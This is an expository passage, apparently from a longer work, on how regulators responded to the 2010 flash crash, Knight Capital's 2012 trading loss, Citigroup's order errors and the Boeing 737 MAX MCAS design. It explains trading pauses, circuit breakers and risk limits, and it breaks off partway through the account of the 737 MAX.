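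The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The official report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an automated program that aimed to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

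Such a rule makes sense only if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's selling target for the next minute would be 900, and if 80,000 traded, it would be 7,200. On May 6 much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They bought some of the fund's contracts, tried to sell them, and ended up trading with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, which raised the program's selling target.

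Other firms bought E-minis and immediately sold the equivalent shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders in the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second.

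At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The price, which had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing buyers back.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Some firms had switched off their trading programs, and the remaining buy and sell orders included "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges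 and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, later cancelled these trades but let those below the 60 percent threshold stand, so anyone who had sold at a 59 percent discount bore the loss.

The stock market already had circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit. Exchanges had adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the lowest trigger was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell less than that during the flash crash. As the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains, an exchange could also halt a single stock, but other exchanges could keep trading it. On May 6 some did so at drastically lower prices.

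### The dispute over the cause

The official report blamed the size and method of the futures sale, in a market that was already short of buyers. Waddell & Reed disagreed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini at the time, and that the price had risen during part of its sale. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data company Nanex, also thought the sale was not to blame. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he blamed a single trader who had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds.

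Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than traditional market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. This costs slower traders money on an ordinary day and speeds up the decline when the market is falling. The researchers could not measure the cost directly because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after they published their first results.

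In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his orders had helped create the conditions for the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept large sell orders in the E-mini market for more than four hours on May 6 and modified them over 81,000 times. At their peak they made up 29 percent of all sell orders.

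Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his illegal gains over about five years at at least $12.8 million. He had already spent four months in a London jail when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped identify other market cheats.

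As part of his settlement with the CFTC, Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. The admission is weak evidence about the cause, since people who settle have reasons to accept the regulator's version. The timing also casts some doubt on the idea that his orders caused the crash, because his program cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

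Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, used data on every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash. They favored the official explanation and built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market produced a similar crash. But the simulation shows only that such a sale could have caused the crash, and they could not rule out that some trading programs were monitoring Sarao's orders.

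They also questioned whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Published reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system started labeling these trades as late. Prices turned at almost the same time, so traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The pause might have made this possible, or its timing might have been a coincidence.

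A third explanation is that the links between markets failed first. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Yueshen describes work with Albert Menkveld showing that prices for the same stocks drifted apart on different exchanges before the crash. Once the E-mini lost its connection to other markets, the mutual fund could sell only to buyers in that one market. They estimate that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make it a victim of the crash. Their paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, calls the evidence for this explanation "suggestive".

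### The first pauses came before the final report

Regulators acted before this argument was settled. The staffs of the SEC and CFTC published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). On June 10, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10 percent within five minutes, its home exchange had to stop trading it for at least five minutes, and every other US exchange had to stop too. The SEC extended the rule to about a thousand large stocks and some funds on September 10, three weeks before the final report.

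A workable solution was already available, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. Exchanges had used circuit breakers for more than twenty years and could already halt individual stocks. The main change was to make a halt apply on every trading venue. Regulators did not need to know who was responsible, because a pause works much the same whether the selling comes from a mutual fund, a high-frequency trader or a spoofer. The Therac-25's single-pulse shutdown likewise worked whatever the cause.

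The SEC approved the pauses as a trial that would expire in December 2010 unless the exchanges asked to extend it. Other measures followed that November, including a ban on stub quotes and the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.

The trial exposed a flaw in the pauses. Because they started only after a stock had traded at an extreme price, one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement that would prevent trades at extreme prices. The SEC approved it on May 31, 2012, again as a trial, and it began operating on April 8, 2013. It had been running for two years when the authorities announced the charges against Sarao.

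### How limit up-limit down works

The replacement is called limit up-limit down. It sets a lower and an upper price for each stock and does not allow trades outside them:

price band = reference price × (1 ± percentage)

The reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5 percent for large companies' shares priced above $3. It is 10 percent for most other shares above $3 and higher for cheaper ones, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.

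For example, if a large company's stock has a reference price of $40, its limits are 5 percent below and above that price, at $38 and $42. If heavy selling pushes the lowest price at which anyone is offering the stock down to $38, the stock enters a "limit state", which can last up to 15 seconds. If buyers take every share on offer at $38 within that time, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise all exchanges stop trading the stock for five minutes. More than 90 percent of limit states end in under five seconds.

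The limits move with the stock's average price. If the average falls to $39, the lower limit drops to $37.05, although changes of 1 percent or less leave the limits where they are. A stock can therefore still lose half its value in an afternoon if it falls gradually or resumes at lower prices after each pause, but it can't go from $40 to one cent in three minutes, as Accenture did.

On the same day in 2012, the SEC also approved tighter circuit breakers for the whole market. According to Nazareth, Citera and colleagues in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, the triggers changed from falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it occurs after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The old breakers had tripped only once since 1988,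 in October 1997. By the SEC's count, the market had fallen by 7 percent in a day 13 times since 1962. The broad indexes fell by 9 to 10 percent at their worst on May 6, 2010, so the new rule would probably have stopped trading that afternoon.

### The failure of August 2015 and its repair

Limit up-limit down had its first severe test on August 24, 2015, when a slump in Chinese shares set off heavy selling as US markets opened. The system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, some of them repeatedly. Some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single stock, sold for far less than the shares they held. These funds and their investors had also been among the main victims of the flash crash.

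Part of the trouble came from how trading resumed. After a pause, a stock could reopen at a price based on only a few orders. If that price was wrong, the new limits set around it were wrong too, and the next trades soon hit them. The limits were also twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading and narrowed at 9:45, while some prices were still recovering.

The exchanges changed the plan through two amendments that took effect in November 2017. Under these, no exchange can resume trading in a paused stock until its home exchange has held an auction to find a new price. If the auction can't match buyers with sellers, the exchange extends it and gradually allows a wider range of prices. An earlier amendment had stopped the system from setting inaccurate limits for stocks that had not traded at the opening. These changes illustrate the fourth test for a durable control, that people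 revise it when it misfires, although the main repair took more than two years.

The SEC made limit up-limit down permanent on April 11, 2019, nearly nine years after the first pauses. SEC (2019) required the exchanges to publish quarterly statistics and an annual review, and to analyze any major market disruption at the agency's request. It also ended the double-width limits in the first 15 minutes of trading. The exchanges' data suggested that this could raise the daily number of stocks reaching a limit in that period from 1.3 to 5.5, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt.

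The evidence that the system worked was reasonably good but not conclusive, and much of it came from the exchanges that ran it and the agency that approved it. SEC economists found fewer extreme, short-lived price swings under the system than under the 2010 pauses, though the result depended on the method. Other SEC research in 2017 found many pauses in smaller stocks and no reduction in obviously mistaken trades. The SEC thought the inaccurate opening limits, since fixed, might explain this. The exchanges had not yet published a data analysis of the repairs that followed August 2015.

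### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the market-wide breakers stopped trading across the country for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 percent. After trading resumed, the index never reached the second trigger at 13 percent, but on three of the four days it closed lower than it had been at the halt. The breakers are supposed to give people time to find out what is happening and place new orders, whatever the right price turns out to be, so the lower closes do not mean that they failed. Every exchange stopped and restarted together, which had not happened with individual stocks in 2010.

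The SEC made the new market-wide breakers permanent in March 2022. The exchanges still test them every year, and MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2025) requires some of its members to take part. In April 2025, new US tariffs set off the worst selling since the pandemic. The S&P 500 fell about 6 percent on April 4, slightly less than the drop that trips the first breaker.

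Limit up-limit down also still gets regular attention. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), submitted in May 2026, describes the same 15-second limit state and five-minute pause, and the exchanges sent the SEC a further amendment three weeks later. The LULD Plan applies the limits only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., a gap that is likely to matter more as trading hours get longer. Exchanges are preparing to trade through the night, and for *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), MEMX asked staff at more than 20 trading firms and other institutions which protections overnight trading would need. The control was still getting this attention fifteen years after the flash crash, so it easily passes the second test, that it outlive the attention that produced it.

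### Whether a nearby limit speeds up selling

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect". Investors who expect trading to stop may rush to sell first, which pushes the price toward the limit and makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, shows how this can happen in a mathematical model even when every investor is rational. In the model, the breaker also makes prices more volatile.

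On January 4, 2016, China's stock exchanges began using a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day after it fell 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon. It reached both again on January 7, when trading resumed for only a minute or two after the first halt and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading, and acknowledged that the circuit breaker had produced a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices toward the threshold.

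The design made a rush to sell more likely. Once the market reopened after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the first two triggers is six points, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. Falls of 5 percent had been common in China during the market turmoil of 2015, so the breaker was bound to trip often. But Chinese share prices were under pressure for other reasons that week, and nobody can tell how far they would have fallen without the breaker.

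The US experience is more reassuring. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the March 2020 halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. If the 7 percent trigger had a strong magnet effect, the 13 percent trigger might also have pulled prices down after trading resumed, but the index never fell that far. Most limit states in individual stocks are short, which suggests that reaching a limit doesn't usually set off a rush to buy or sell. This evidence doesn't show how much of the selling before a limit was reached came from fear of a halt. Badly timed limits can also cause unnecessary halts. When US limits still narrowed at 9:45 a.m., more than 21 percent of all limit states and pauses occurred in the next five minutes.

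China also had no trial period to discover such problems. The US exchanges applied limit up-limit down to the largest stocks first and revised it for six years before it became permanent. Chinese regulators applied their breaker to the whole market at once and dropped it when it misfired.

### The slow start of the audit trail

The flash crash also showed that regulators could not easily find out who had traded what. They took almost five months to produce the official account, and longer to find Sarao. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that would track every order for US stocks and options from the moment a customer placed it.

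The SEC did not approve the detailed plan until November 2016. A year later the exchanges missed their first deadline for reporting data, and in 2019 they replaced the company building the system. Brokers began reporting data in 2020, ten years after the crash. Running the database cost several times the original estimate. Brokers objected to paying for it, and civil liberties advocates and some politicians objected to a government-ordered record of ordinary investors' trades. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and birth years, and a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for dividing the costs.

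The trading pauses had met far less opposition. They cost little once exchanges had programmed them, and all three public comments on the permanent version supported it. The audit trail costs a lot every year and mostly benefits investigators. It also would not have recorded the sale that started the argument in 2010, because it does not cover futures. These differences may help explain why regulators could add pauses so much faster than they could improve their ability to find the causes of a crash.

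### The Treasury market after October 2014

The market for US government debt had its own flash event on October 15, 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then jumped back, with no news to explain it. Such a large move was very unusual in a market that investors treat as the safest in the world. The Treasury Department, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC investigated, and their joint report, published nine months later, found no single cause.

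Disagreement about the cause can't by itself explain the slower response in the Treasury market, since people also disagreed about what caused the flash crash. The more important difference was that the SEC could ask the stock exchanges to write a common rule, while no single agency had the same control over the Treasury market, where much of the trading took place directly between dealers and their customers. The agencies were also under less pressure to act, because few people outside finance noticed the event and no ordinary investors had sold shares for a cent. Nor did they have an existing rule that they could quickly extend to the whole market.

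The first major change came in July 2017, when brokers had to start reporting their Treasury trades to FINRA so that regulators could see more of the market. In December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that will require many more Treasury trades to go through a central clearinghouse, which guarantees that both sides pay, but the rule was more a response to a severe disruption of the market in March 2020. In February 2025 the SEC postponed the rule's deadlines by a year. The SEC had adopted another rule in February 2024 that would have required more high-speed trading firms to register as dealers and submit to closer supervision, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that November.

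## Knight Capital: a rule that existed before the failure

On August 1, 2012, software at the broker Knight Capital flooded US stock markets with unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. After the flash crash, regulators had to extend trading pauses to the whole market, but the remedy for Knight's failure was already law. The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of it had applied to Knight since July 2011.

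The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC was enforcing its own rule, so the order covers the controls Knight lacked in more detail than why its managers had not built them.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The router had once used a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the router's program, which accidentally disabled the counter for Power Peg, and nobody retested the function. For the next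 seven years, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated that function. Knight began installing the code in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

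At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages, much as a Therac-25 operator had stopped paying attention to malfunction codes.

When trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, even though another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

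Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading, because the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They had reason to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day of use. But removing it left Power Peg on those servers, and new orders set off the same fault there.

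Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Its trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### What the market access rule required

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC found that Knight did not fully meet any of the rule's main requirements.

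| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automated limits that block orders once a customer, or the broker as a whole, would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| Automated checks for duplicate orders and for mistakes in price or size | Checks on orders entering the router, but no adequate checks on orders leaving it |
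| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document, to which staff added one trading desk only in July 2012 |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider whether the router might malfunction |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight had a control that kept orders within 9.5 percent of the market price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

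When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

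Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department organized a review and concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, which could not reveal missing controls. In its first year, then, the rule was binding but relied heavily on firms to judge their own compliance, and the SEC had not yet brought a case against anyone for breaking it.

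### How a capital limit would have stopped the orders

A simple firm-wide limit is a sum that the system checks before it releases each order:

existing positions + outstanding orders + new order ≤ limit

The sum has to add purchases and short sales together. Subtracting one from the other would have made Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions look like $350 million.

If Knight had set the limit at $1 billion and started the day with no positions, the system would have blocked new orders after a little under seven minutes, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. If losses had been proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $69 million instead of $460 million. The real pace probably varied, especially after the failed fix, but this would have changed only when the positions reached the limit.

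The right limit is hard to choose for a firm that handles a tenth of the market, because one set too low would block customers' legitimate orders. Limits on individual accounts can be tighter. At the same average pace, the $2 million limit on Knight's temporary account would have taken effect in less than a second if Knight had connected it to the router.

The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further order it sends to fill that request must be a mistake. Both this comparison and a capital limit work even if no one knows what has gone wrong.

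### Why the SEC enforced the old rule

In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule, but exchanges had already brought their own cases. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, mentions a Nasdaq settlement with the broker Jefferies in December 2011 and a Chicago options exchange's settlement with Woodmere Trading in September 2012.

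The SEC had little need for a new control aimed at Knight's error, because the existing rule required limits that would have contained it. A rule against leaving old code on servers would have been narrower and would have repeated a mistake the SEC criticized Knight for. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks had accidentally used test data to generate prices when the market opened, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

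Enforcement also clarified the rule. WilmerHale pointed out that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on it, so brokers could learn from the order what the agency expected. Some findings, such as the lack of a second technician to check new code, were more detailed than the rule's text. More guidance followed, and FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still refers brokers to the SEC staff's April 2014 answers to common questions and to FINRA's 2015 notice on supervising trading algorithms.

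### Regulation SCI and the brokers it left out

In November 2014, the SEC adopted a broader rule about market technology, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which it had proposed in March 2013. The rule requires the organizations it covers to maintain written policies for keeping their systems working. They must also correct problems, report them to the SEC and inform their members, as Orrick's *SEC Adopts New Rules to Strengthen Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) explains.

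The regulation covered about 44 organizations at first, according to Mondaq, including stock exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger private trading venues. It probably would not have covered SMARS, the broker's own router that failed at Knight. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* notes that, among brokers, it covered only those that ran a qualifying trading venue or routed orders as part of an exchange. Even if Knight had run a large enough venue, the regulation would have been aimed at that venue's systems.

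The SEC deliberately left brokers out. Two of its commissioners had reportedly urged it to include brokers with their own high-volume trading platforms, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The SEC preferred to expand its oversight gradually, and its chair, Mary Jo White, told staff to study whether brokers needed a similar framework.

In 2023, more than a decade after Knight's loss, the SEC proposed expanding Regulation SCI to cover brokers that met either of two thresholds. KPMG's *SEC Proposal to Expand Regulation SCI* describes these as at least 5 percent of the industry's total assets, or at least 10 percent of average daily dollar volume in any of several markets, including US-listed shares, for four of the previous six months. The SEC put Knight's share at about 10 percent, right at the second threshold, but because that figure is approximate, it is uncertain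 whether the firm would have qualified.

When the SEC proposed applying Reg SCI to brokers, Wall Street's main lobby group objected that the regulation was not designed for them (Jarvis, 2023, *SEC Faces Pushback On Plan To Apply Reg SCI To Brokers*). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal, according to the SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025).

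The original regulation remains in force, but enforcement can be very slow. In September 2026 the SEC fined OTC Link, which runs trading venues for shares not listed on an exchange, $575,000. Bureaucracy Times' *SEC Flagged OTC Link's Access-Control Problem in 2016* (2026) traces one of the faults behind the fine to an examination for fiscal year 2016, when the company's policy on access to its systems was still a draft. Examiners raised the problem again in 2019 and 2022, but the company still had no formal policy in fiscal year 2023, although the regulation requires "prompt action" to fix such deficiencies.

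### Whether Knight's loss was enough of a lesson

Knight's loss was about 38 times its penalty, so the market had arguably already punished the firm. The loss left Knight short of capital, and eleven months later its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO. Competitors therefore had a strong reason to avoid a similar loss. If that was enough to make them fix their systems, the SEC's rule added little.

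Errors at Citigroup's London trading business are evidence against this view. In January 2021, staff there asked for some checks to be switched off because another system already performed them. A bug also disabled a separate check for duplicate orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), nobody noticed until May, when a single client order generated 1,066,493 child orders at a rate of about 600 a second. An exchange spotted the abnormal orders, but Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no warning because the disabled check was supposed to trigger it. As at Knight, a software change had removed a safeguard without anyone realizing, and the router kept repeating orders.

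A larger error followed on May 2, 2022. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one, and the value the trader checked came out as minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected number and missed the minus sign. The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest.

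The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket before the rest reached a trading algorithm. Further checks suspended most of the remainder, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. One monitoring team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the cancellation. The two British regulators fined the firm a combined £61.6 million.

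The London desk had no "hard block", a limit that traders cannot override, on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one for about nine years, since around 2013, soon after Knight's loss and close to the SEC's settlement. The date alone can't show whether the New York desk was reacting to the loss or to the American market access rule. But the London desk could read about the loss too, and it was not subject to the rule. This suggests that the loss alone was not enough to make a desk add a hard block, although the two desks may have differed in other ways.

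Having a rule was not enough either. Britain had its own rules on algorithmic trading, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had breached them from April 2018 to May 2022. The regulator had raised concerns about the firm's controls every year from 2018. In 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of hard blocks and soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can override. Citigroup's self-assessment in March 2021 found weaknesses on all 11 issues the regulator had listed and proposed 59 actions. The firm was still fixing those weaknesses when the 2022 error happened.

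One of the weaker controls also shows how a temporary exception can become normal. This control suspended orders in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error in May 2022.

### Missing limits in recent US cases

American examiners were also still finding some of Knight's faults at other firms. In December 2025, FINRA reported that some brokers had no reasonable limits on orders or capital, and that others had limits too loose for their business. Some raised a customer's credit limit for the day but had no procedure for lowering it again. Others relied on an exchange's controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA did not say how many firms had each fault.

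Penalties in individual cases could be small. In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, the firm had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks until July 2025. FINRA's case against GTS Securities ended in a total fine of $100,000. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports that GTS's price limits were much looser than the ones exchanges used to identify obvious mistakes. From October 2019 until at least January 2022, GTS also had no written procedures for deciding when staff could switch off a control.

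These cases can support either view of the rule. Regulators were penalizing firms for weak controls without waiting for another loss like Knight's, as they should. But for a large firm, an $85,000 fine may cost less than fixing the problem. The rule's successes are also much harder to count than its failures, because the public rarely hears about orders that a broker's system blocks before they reach the market.

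## Boeing 737 MAX: one crash was tolerated, the second changed the law

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets, and on both flights software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, reminded pilots of a procedure and let the MAX keep flying. After the second, it grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress changed the law on certifying airliners.

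Knight Capital had broken an existing rule, but Boeing and the FAA both concluded after the Lion Air crash that the MAX had complied with the rules. The fullest account of how they reached that conclusion is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote it, are harsh on both organizations, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quote many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) is more restrained and agrees on most of the main facts.

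### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and did not think it had time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits low, partly because ground crews in the 1960s often loaded luggage by hand. The engines on the previous version cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and farther forward.

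The new position changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the MAX's nose was already high, extra thrust pushed it higher. In one test maneuver, a tight turn at high speed, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, whereas FAA rules call for smooth resistance. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

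The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. In the version that crashed, it worked in four steps:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each movement could last up to 10 seconds.
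3. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim switches.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the reading was still high.

The cycle could continue until the pilots used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric power. MCAS could not detect implausible readings. On the Ethiopian flight, the faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing up by about 75 degrees just after takeoff. The other sensor showed a normal climb, but MCAS was not using it.

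Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed conditions and allowed it to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. That March, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change. It also judged repeated false activations to be no worse than one, although each activation adds to the previous one unless the pilots have fully reversed it.

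### What Boeing did not tell pilots and the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, because that training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. In June 2013, its staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact." They decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabilizer. Boeing also dropped a planned warning light for MCAS failures, which would have alerted pilots to the system's existence.

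A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA was among those who agreed to the 2013 plan. This practice, called delegation, lets a company's staff perform checks on the regulator's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had originally kept approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS for itself, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

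On the morning of March 30, 2016, MAX program managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew.

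Several people at Boeing had come close to identifying the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic." The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA. In December 2015, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. The following June, an engineer wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty. Days later, another engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position, but did not think this was a safety problem. Michael Teal, the program's chief engineer, approved the design without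 knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

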